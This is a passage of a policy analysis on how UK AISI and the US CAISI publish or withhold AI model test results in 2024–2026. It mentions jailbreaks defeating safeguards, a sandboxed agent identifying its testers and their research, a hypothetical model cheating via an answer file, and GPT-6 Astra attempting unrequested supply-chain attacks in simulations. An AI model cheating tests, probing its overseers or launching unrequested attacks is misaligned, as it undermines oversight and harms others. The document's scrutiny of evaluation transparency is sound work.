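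The institute also published enough of its method for readers to see a weakness in the grading. An AI model graded the science answers. It rarely accepted an answer that human graders had judged incorrect, but it was less reliable on partly correct ones. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between human graders, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The "correct" scores are therefore more trustworthy than the "partially correct" ones.

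But nobody could use the report to choose a chatbot. Green complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without a jailbreak, and a school or company couldn't find out whether it was using Green. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers also didn't know whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

The safeguards chart covered four models and left out Yellow without explanation. The summary at the top of the report said that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that four popular chatbots were vulnerable and that the institute had tested five. Without a sentence in the report explaining Yellow's absence, a reader could easily conclude that the fifth model had resisted the attacks, when the institute may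 never have tried them on it.

The case for anonymity was fairly weak here. The models were already on sale, so their existence and general abilities were no longer secret. Naming Green might have drawn malicious users to it, but they could have discovered its weakness by typing in a question. The Frontier Model Forum's later guidelines warn against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but favour naming models that are already public. UK AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, so the companies could act on the results even though their customers couldn't.

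The report was also a small part of the institute's work. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, mentioned an earlier pre-release test of a frontier model but gave no results. By its first anniversary in November 2024, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models.

### Two years of tests in one report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools results from two years of research on more than 30 systems. It does not label models or companies. Many of its charts have a line showing the best result so far, plotted against model release dates.

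This format shows how fast the frontier is moving. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career, and two years later the best models completed about 50%. Readers also learn that the testers normally ran each task ten times, and how they calculated the error bars. But a line that tracks only the best result so far would look the same if a company released a model that was worse than its last one, or if most companies were far behind the leader.

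Some charts also stop short of the most dangerous material. UK AISI built a simulated computer network with nine "flags" to find, each marking a further step in an attack, and published results for only the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three and seldom found the other two. A reader might assume that the six later flags were beyond every model, but the chart gives no evidence either way. (It shows how models did on each flag separately, so failure at an early flag doesn't imply failure at a later one.)

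The report's best-known figure shows how leaving models unnamed can lead to a misleading headline. UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many harmful biology requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That wording suggests that safeguards in general had become 40 times stronger. But the figure compares only two models on one kind of misuse, and the full report warns that some recent systems are still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. If the models had been named, readers would have known whether the gap reflected one company's improvement or an existing difference between two companies.

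UK AISI wrote in the press release that protection "still varies across companies", but it did not name the companies with weaker protection, which would be the most useful fact for anyone buying an AI system. It explained that it wanted to show broad trends, not to compare developers. That is a reasonable aim for one report, and a problem only if no other report makes the comparison. UK AISI has since published some results on named models.

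### When harmless facts reveal a secret

Two facts that are each safe to publish can reveal a secret when combined. The Trends Report's charts hide the models' names but plot them by release date, which is public. If only one leading model came out in a particular month, a reader can match the point to that launch and work out whose score it is. Plotting the results by half-year would have made this harder and still shown the trend.

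AI can now do this kind of detective work. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it placed an AI agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. Although AISI had taken some precautions to hide where the agent was, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. People who want to identify an anonymous model can use similar software to analyse published reports.

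Checking findings one at a time will miss this danger, so someone also has to read the finished report alongside everything else that is public, including the institute's earlier reports and the developer's system card. The developer can help because it knows what it is about to announce. The testing body should also record which facts it has withheld and why, so that a different team doesn't release one of them a year later.

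### An invented evaluation with twelve findings

Suppose a testing body evaluates Heron, a model that the invented company Calder is about to release, and plans to publish on launch day. The testers tested the model with its safeguards off, except for finding 6, which concerns the cyber safeguards, and findings 10 and 11, which concern the biology safeguards.

| Finding | Reason to withhold | Decision for launch day |
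|---|---|---|
| 1. Heron solved 62 of 100 private cyber tasks | None for the score | Publish the score, keep the tasks secret |
| 2. It solved four of those by finding an answer file the testers had left within reach | The file's location would help later models cheat | Publish the number only |
| 3. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs | The network is still in use | Publish the result without the network plan |
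| 4. During one run it found an unknown flaw in real file-transfer software | Unfixed weakness | Tell the software's maker, publish after a patch or a deadline |
| 5. In Calder's own tests, a planned monitoring system blocked 95% of similar cyber requests | Proprietary | Withhold until Calder announces the system |
| 6. A jailbreak defeated the cyber safeguards; Calder has fixed it, but it still works on a rival's model | Unfixed weakness | Withhold and tell the rival |
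| 7. Heron answered 142 of 200 private biology questions correctly; experts averaged 90 | None for the score | Publish the score, keep the questions secret |
| 8. It answered 11 of the 12 questions about one pathogen correctly | Hazardous detail | Include only in the total for finding 7 |
| 9. With Heron, 18 of 40 novices wrote a usable laboratory protocol; with internet search alone, 8 of 40 did | The protocols contain hazardous detail | Publish the numbers only |
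| 10. Heron refused all 50 harmful biology requests when testers asked directly | None | Publish |
| 11. With a jailbreak, it answered 46 of the same 50 | Unfixed weakness; Calder needs three weeks | Withhold until the fix |
| 12. Government scientists used classified knowledge to confirm one of its answers about a weapon | Classified | Withhold |

An early draft also divides the biology score by topic. Heron answered 61 of 80 questions on general biology correctly, and 70 of 108 on laboratory methods. Neither figure is dangerous. But the two topics account for only 188 of the 200 questions and 131 of the 142 correct answers. Anyone who subtracts will discover a third topic with 12 questions, which the testers didn't want to name and on which Heron got 11 right. The testers delete the division by topic and publish this:

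> We tested Heron before its release, with its safeguards off unless we state otherwise. It solved 62 of 100 private cyber tasks. In four of these it found an answer file that we had left within reach, so we count 58. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs. Heron answered 142 of 200 private biology questions correctly, compared with an average of 90 for human experts. In a study of 80 novices, 18 of the 40 who used Heron wrote a usable laboratory protocol, compared with 8 of the 40 who used only internet search. With its safeguards on, Heron refused all 50 harmful biology requests when we asked directly.

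Every sentence in the report is true, but a careful reader would still come away with several false beliefs. The worst is that the biology safeguards have a perfect record, when a jailbreak defeats them 92% of the time and will keep working for three weeks after launch. The reader would also assume that Heron had shown its cyber skills only in artificial exercises, because the report omits the flaw in real software. The report gives the overall biology score of 71% but leaves out the score of 92% on the pathogen that worried the testers most. It also doesn't mention weapons specialists, so the reader might suppose that none had been involved.

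Some of the omissions make Heron look safer, but omitting finding 5 could make it look more dangerous. Readers may expect ordinary customers to get a tool that solves 58 of 100 cyber tasks, when Calder's monitoring system might block most such requests. Calder therefore has a reason to let the testers mention the system, even though the agreement allows it to refuse.

The testers can correct much of this without releasing anything dangerous. They should hold back finding 10 until finding 11 can appear beside it, since the perfect refusal rate is misleading on its own. They could also ask Calder to approve one sentence about the monitoring system. For the rest, they could add a standard note saying that the report covers only unclassified tests, that it may leave out weaknesses awaiting a fix, and that an overall score can hide much higher scores on particular topics. The note has to appear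 in every report the testing body publishes, because if it appeared only when the testers had withheld something, attackers could use it to work out which models were worth a closer look.

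## Who approves publication, and how that changed in the United States in 2026

After the testers have sorted their findings and drafted a report, several other parties can still block or change it. Contracts and laws set out some of their powers. Others come from influence over the testing body's staff, budget or access to models, and in the United States in 2026 this influence seems to have mattered more than any written power.

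### Six parties that can stop a report

| Party | What it is entitled to protect | Powers in writing | Powers in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its proprietary information | Under NIST's 2018 template, 30 days to comment and a right to refuse release of its secrets | It can stop sending models |
| Testing body | Test questions still in use, and the accuracy of its results | It writes the draft and sorts the findings | It can choose not to publish |
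| Parent department (Commerce in the US, DSIT in the UK) | The government's legal duties and its other dealings with the company | General authority over its own staff | It can change the testing body's budget, name and mission |
| Security agencies | Classified information | Control over the release of what they have classified | They can take over the testing |
| Head of government's office | National security and a consistent policy across departments | In the US, the president's general authority over the executive branch | It can remove the testing body's director |
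| Foreign partners | Information they shared in confidence | Whatever the sharing agreement provides | They can delay access to models made in their country |

Nobody on this list is entitled to protection from embarrassment. But a department that dislikes a finding can always call it sensitive, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the finding is sensitive or just embarrassing unless the department has to name the interest at stake and the sentence that harms it.

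Security agencies can prevent publication more easily than developers or ministers can. A developer or minister has to object to a draft, but when an agency runs the test in a classified setting, the results are classified from the start and someone else has to argue for releasing them. A government can therefore end publication by moving a test from a civilian body to a security agency, without anyone refusing permission for a report.

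### April and May: a director leaves and an announcement disappears

In April 2026 the White House abruptly asked the head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. The Wall Street Journal reported this in June, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director, so one person holds two of the positions from which someone might defend a report.

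The administration was already considering giving the testing to someone else. On 4 May, two unnamed sources described a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Both said work on it was fairly far along. A White House official responded that any policy announcement would come directly from the president.

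CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing", with "updated MOUs", so at least those two agreements were still memoranda of understanding.

The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had instructed CAISI to take it down while work on an executive order continued. The White House statement in the article doesn't address the removal. A likely reason is that the announcement presented CAISI as the government's main tester while the White House was deciding whether CAISI should have that role. Hazardous detail can't have been the reason, because the announcement contained no scores,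 attacks or test questions.

### What the order of 2 June put in writing

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put three officials in charge of a new testing system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

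The officials had 60 days to produce two things, one of which was the classified cyber benchmark, with its threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before deciding which models cross the threshold, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department is not on that shorter list.

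The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it before the public. The government gets up to 30 days of access before the partners do, and the partners may get the model well before the public launch. Testers could therefore have more than 30 days to finish a report by launch day.

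The order has no rule on publishing test results. Officials are to share the classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which allows some outside readers but does not guarantee public access. The order neither requires CAISI to stop publishing nor makes anyone responsible for approving its reports.

The White House's reasons, given in the opening section, are that advanced AI creates new national security problems and that the government wants to harden computer systems against attack and keep adversaries from stealing American technology. This is a good argument for keeping the details of a cyber test secret, since an attacker could learn what to use a model for from a list of the attacks it can carry out. But the classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so the argument doesn't obviously extend to CAISI's work on chemistry or biology. Even in cyber,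 it is a weaker argument for keeping a headline score secret.

### The reported instruction to stop publishing

In the week after President Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. It named one of the officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office is part of the White House. CAISI would still evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies. The Journal attributed all of this to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

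White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied on the record, calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort". She said the entire administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross. In the remarks the Journal printed, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

The evidence that CAISI's reports stopped is stronger than the evidence about who stopped them. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had ceased, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was no longer publishing its research. The account of Cairncross's part in stopping the reports still depends on the Journal's sources.

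A short pause would have been reasonable while the government decided which cyber findings to classify, because a report might contain one. But the order's deadline for designing the new system was around 1 August, and the silence lasted at least three months longer. Officials might answer that implementation continues after the design is finished, but then the pause has no clear end.

The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to play a larger part in model evaluation, and the order was a win for both. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Others saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. The halt could reflect both a security concern and a struggle for control.

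OpenAI sided with CAISI. According to the Journal's sources, the company had talked to officials about preserving the unit's power. It also published a policy blueprint that asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the unit could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

None of this commits OpenAI to publication. A developer might prefer CAISI because it knows the staff, and because security officials seem more likely to call a model risky and slow its release. OpenAI also reportedly sought editorial control over private evaluators' reports, though it disputed part of that account.

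White House advisers who were wary of heavy testing worried instead that an overzealous process, whoever ran it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation. The Journal reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar, was among those giving this warning. In late June Sacks wrote publicly that the president had been right to be "pro-innovation" and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks was arguing against delaying or restricting models. Publishing an assessment after a model's release doesn't delay the model, so someone could agree with him and still want CAISI's reports to be public again.

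By then the White House was also influencing model releases. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to one source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC later reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government would now have to approve such partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official responded that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

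If the unnamed sources are right, Cairncross's office had a say in both when a company released a model to the public and whether the government published its assessment. A company that needs the office's goodwill to launch a product has little reason to object if the assessment isn't published.

### A framework that only the companies can read

On 4 August, White House staff met AI companies to go over the new framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present but could not establish whether the text was final. CBS News later reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September.

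Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three sources who said that the White House never planned to publish the framework and that only participating companies would learn the details. The White House declined to comment. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* quotes without names. By their account:

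- a covered model is a closed one (its developer doesn't release the model itself for download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition;
- the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did;
- officials from across the administration would carry out the review, with no single office or agency in charge;
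- the government would like models that are as close as possible to the version for public release.

Involving many officials could make publication harder, because each office that shares a review can object to a report and none has a clear duty to issue one. The limits on access are easier to defend because they protect an unreleased model from theft. They also weaken the case for withholding the findings, since a government that has secured the model and logged every user can publish a score without exposing the model.

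The administration has a legal reason to keep the benchmark secret, because the order classifies it. The order doesn't classify the framework or require the White House to publish it. Officials discussed the framework with a range of companies, which suggests they didn't regard all of it as a state secret, though some company staff may hold clearances. Even if the exact danger threshold has to stay secret, that doesn't justify concealing how long a review lasts, who conducts it or what happens to the results.

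Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini found no explanation for the secrecy. The reason might have been national security, or the White House might not have wanted comments from outside experts. McGuire's point is stronger because the scheme is voluntary. If a law required companies to take part, Congress would at least have debated it in public. Under this scheme, outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping to its agreement.

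Later that month, Taylor (2026) made the broader argument, in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, that safety benchmarks should be "public and interpretable". Jake Taylor, whose biography there credits him with establishing CAISI, now runs an AI company. He contrasted two news stories from that summer, one about AI systems that hacked outside organisations during tests and the other about an OpenAI system that produced new mathematics with proofs anyone could check. The comparison with mathematics favours his argument, because a published proof doesn't help attackers. Still, his argument works well for scoring rules and for tests that the government no longer uses.

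Outsiders have since obtained some records of the framework through a lawsuit. They may never learn much about the NSA's benchmark, including its threshold and which models have crossed it.

### An informal line to the White House

In October Reuters reported that officials from the testing agency, by then called CAISSI, were to move to the White House. On 8 November the Associated Press said the agency's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't identify. It cited two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff.

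The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It instead issued a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and about a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. In the statement, the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the field.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued more broadly that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion, which pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought that working closer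 to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, which matters a lot to such a small body.

CAISSI's independence was always limited, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The centre has no law of its own that protects its director or its right to publish, and the White House had removed a director months before the reported change. The informality of the new arrangement is more worrying. Congress or a court can examine a formal decision by the Commerce Secretary to block a report, but if a White House aide suggests over the phone that a draft could wait, there may be no record that anyone blocked it.

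The administration could fix much of this without revealing anything secret. It could publish a rule that names the official who approves reports, sets a deadline and requires written reasons for any refusal. The reasons could stay classified where necessary.

On 24 November, CAISI asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The comment period is open until 22 February. The draft shows that CAISI can publish on testing methods again, but the reported June instruction covered assessments of particular models, and the draft doesn't include one.

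### Britain kept publishing, and nearly lost access

UK AISI kept publishing during the same months. It even published the embarrassing incident report on its own test agents.

UK AISI isn't obviously more independent than its American counterpart. It is part of DSIT, and a minister could presumably tell it to stop publishing. But the British government has strong reasons to let it continue. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a visit to the United Nations in September to argue that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That would be hard to argue if nobody could read the institute's work.

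Britain is in a weak position because many of the models it most wants to test are American. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, attributes this to a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Most later coverage repeats Politico. The main exception is the Bloomberg article in Business Standard, for which a British official separately confirmed the report.

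Mint's fuller account of Politico's story, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

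That last claim is hard to assess. Earlier in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American testers had already finished with Astra, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

The request's link to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain. UK AISI had no access to that model before its launch on 1 September, and Mint treats this as a sign that Anthropic was following the request. But Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch, and it isn't clear when the White House first asked. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete's letter says only that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

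The companies were formally free to refuse. In June, however, the government had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market temporarily, Forlini reported. A developer would have had that in mind when the White House asked for its cooperation.

This kind of delay can make a British report late, but it gives the US government no say over the wording. If UK AISI had to wait until the American review ended, trusted partners could be using a model for up to two weeks before British testers had even their automated test results. The developer would also have less time to act on British advice before the public launch.

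The request may have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the Telegraph, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and adds that the institute will get models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. Neither newspaper mentions any conditions on what UK AISI may publish about the models.

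## Choosing how to publish, and what has been published so far

After everyone who must approve a finding has done so, the testing body still has to choose where to publish it. That choice determines who writes the public account and how soon it comes out.

### Four channels

| Channel | Who controls the wording | When it appears | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government report on a named model | The testing body, after any review by the developer and other officials | Usually within about five weeks of launch | Partly, if the tests are public and anyone can run the model |
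| Joint report by two governments | Both testing bodies, so either can hold it up | A week after launch in the latest case | Partly, as above |
| Summary in the developer's system card | The developer | Usually on launch day | Only if the testing body publishes too |
| Private briefing | The testing body | Before launch, if the schedule allows | No |

A government report can come out quickly when no developer has a right to review it. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, and the results went online nine days later, on 17 July. By comparison, NIST's research template gives a partner company 30 days just to comment.

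The latest joint report took a week, even though needing two governments to agree ought to make such reports slower. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download it by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so companies could read it before they could install the model. The two bodies ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. A joint report contains one set of results, so it doesn't count as two independent tests.

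A system card gives readers some government findings on launch day, when they most want them, but the developer decides which ones to quote.

Private briefings are the hardest channel to study, but in May 2026 UK AISI disclosed two earlier internal estimates of how fast AI cyber abilities were growing. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Officials could therefore have known the first figure half a year before the public did. Neither estimate would help an attacker, but the first was soon out of date, and the possibility of an early mistake is a decent reason to brief officials before publishing.

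The American centre has also used a private partner. FedScoop reports that Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it developed with the centre. The models got roughly half of the 600 questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use. Scale presented these results in October 2026, when the centre itself was not publishing.

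### Twelve reports on named models

Between November 2024 and October 2026, the two testing bodies published at least twelve reports whose main purpose was to give results for named models. UK AISI's index of its posts lists the British and joint reports. The count excludes anonymous and pooled reports, papers about methods, and UK AISI's reports on its own security incident.

| Date | Published by | Model | Tested before release? | What the tests measured | Withheld |
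|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2024 | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Yes | Biology, cyber, software development, safeguards | Private test questions |
| 18 Dec 2024 | Both | OpenAI o1 | Yes | Biology, cyber, software development | Private test questions |
| Sept 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | No | Performance, cost, security, censorship | Unclear |
| 26 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 yes, others unclear | Alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) | Unclear |
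| 12 Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship | Unclear |
| April 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | Cyber | Private tasks, access terms, test dates |
| 30 April 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Unclear | Cyber | Private tasks |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics, cost | Tasks from two private tests |
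| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | Cyber | Private tasks |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | No | General and cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking, safeguards | Tasks from four private tests |
| 23 July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | After launch, before download | Cyber | Private tasks |
| 28 Sept 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Unrequested attacks in simulations | Unclear |

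Only four of the twelve reports definitely include a test from before release. The GPT-5.5 report shows that a report published after release can still matter. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview at cyberattacks and was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. On the day of the report, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the practical difference between the two models was that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

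The reports on Chinese models cover some subjects that the reports on American models don't. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, includes a test of political censorship. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, and 7% when they asked in English.

### Five reports and more than 40 evaluations

By 5 May 2026 the American centre had published five of these reports, including the two from 2024 under its original name. That day it announced that it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", so it seems to publish about one in eight.

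The true rate could be very different, mainly because NIST's announcement uses the word "such" right after a sentence about evaluations under agreements with developers. (Some press coverage, including The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, omitted the word.) DeepSeek and Moonshot have no known agreement with CAISI, so the 40 may not include tests of their models. In that case, only the two reports from 2024 count, and the rate falls below 5%.

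NIST also hasn't said what counts as one evaluation. If CAISI tests one model for cyber, chemical and biological risks, that could be one evaluation or three. If it is three, and the total includes Chinese models, then 40 evaluations would cover about 13 models, and the centre had published results on seven, or just over half. The announcement is therefore compatible with a publication rate from under 5% to just over half. Some of the models were still unreleased in May, so the centre may have been waiting to report on them.

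The British figures are easier to use because UK AISI counts systems. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 and published reports of this kind on five named models, or at most one in six. The American centre could clarify its own rate, without revealing anything about a particular product, by publishing each year the number of models it had tested and how many of those had since been released.

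### Do Chinese models get more reports?

The twelve reports from CAISI and UK AISI are split evenly between American and Chinese models, but each body has published mostly on one country's models. Counting joint reports, five of CAISI's seven cover Chinese models, and six of UK AISI's eight cover American ones. CAISI has published no report devoted to an American model since December 2024.

Confidentiality terms are the obvious explanation for CAISI's pattern. CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model and receives no secrets from its developer. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the full 21-page report, describes how CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore had nothing to review and could not withdraw CAISI's access.

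The same report, however, contains scores for three American models. CAISI measured them with their system-level safeguards off, meaning the filters that developers run alongside a model. The public can't get these versions, so the developers presumably supplied them. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, the results were:

| Model | Score on ExploitBench |
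|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |

Whatever the testing agreements contain, they evidently didn't stop CAISI from publishing how good three American models are at hacking. CAISI put those numbers in an appendix to a report about GLM-5.2, but it could have put them in a report about Mythos Preview.

The dates also make the confidentiality explanation less likely. The American institute published its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within four months of signing memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. If those memoranda allowed publication in 2024, they probably still allowed it in 2025, at least until CAISI renegotiated them. UK AISI depends on the same companies' goodwill and has kept publishing reports about their models. Its terms may be looser, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with them because it lacks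 the backing of American law and the American president.

Politics explains the pattern better. The Trump administration ordered NIST to compare DeepSeek with American models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and credited the president's AI Action Plan. NIST titled its own announcement *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. An administration that wants to show an American lead has much more reason to publish tests of Chinese models than the weaknesses of American ones. This affects which results people see, even if the results on Chinese models are correct.

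Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described the order reported in June 2026 as covering public reports on leading AI models, but CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July. Either the order never applied to Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. The more complete halt in publication that the Associated Press described in November therefore seems to have begun after July.

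### Inside the DeepSeek V4 Pro report

Reports on open-weight models are also the easiest to check, because an outsider can run the same model. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the leading American models, compared with about two months in DeepSeek's own results.

CAISI used nine benchmarks and combined them with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

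1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months earlier.

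The gap comes from only some of the tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. But on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Readers can rerun the mathematics tests, where the models look nearly level, but PortBench is private, so they have to trust CAISI about the much larger gap there. A public hacking benchmark also shows a large gap, with V4 Pro at 32% and GPT-5.5 at 71%, though CAISI notes that it estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks.

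CAISI also took two steps to make the private results more believable. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test, to show it had set the model up correctly. A testing body could do both for an American model without revealing anything confidential, although readers couldn't rerun a closed model with its safeguards off.

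### What developers publish about government tests

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how far a developer's account and a government's can differ. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026), on launch day, 3 September. In the summary, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework. UK AISI published a post 25 days later.

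By then, part of the British finding had apparently reached the public through other routes. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, describes the UK evaluation, probably based on OpenAI's launch documents. It also describes a separate simulation, presumably OpenAI's own, in which Astra set off 34 serious warnings across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only those figures would think Astra was the better-behaved model.

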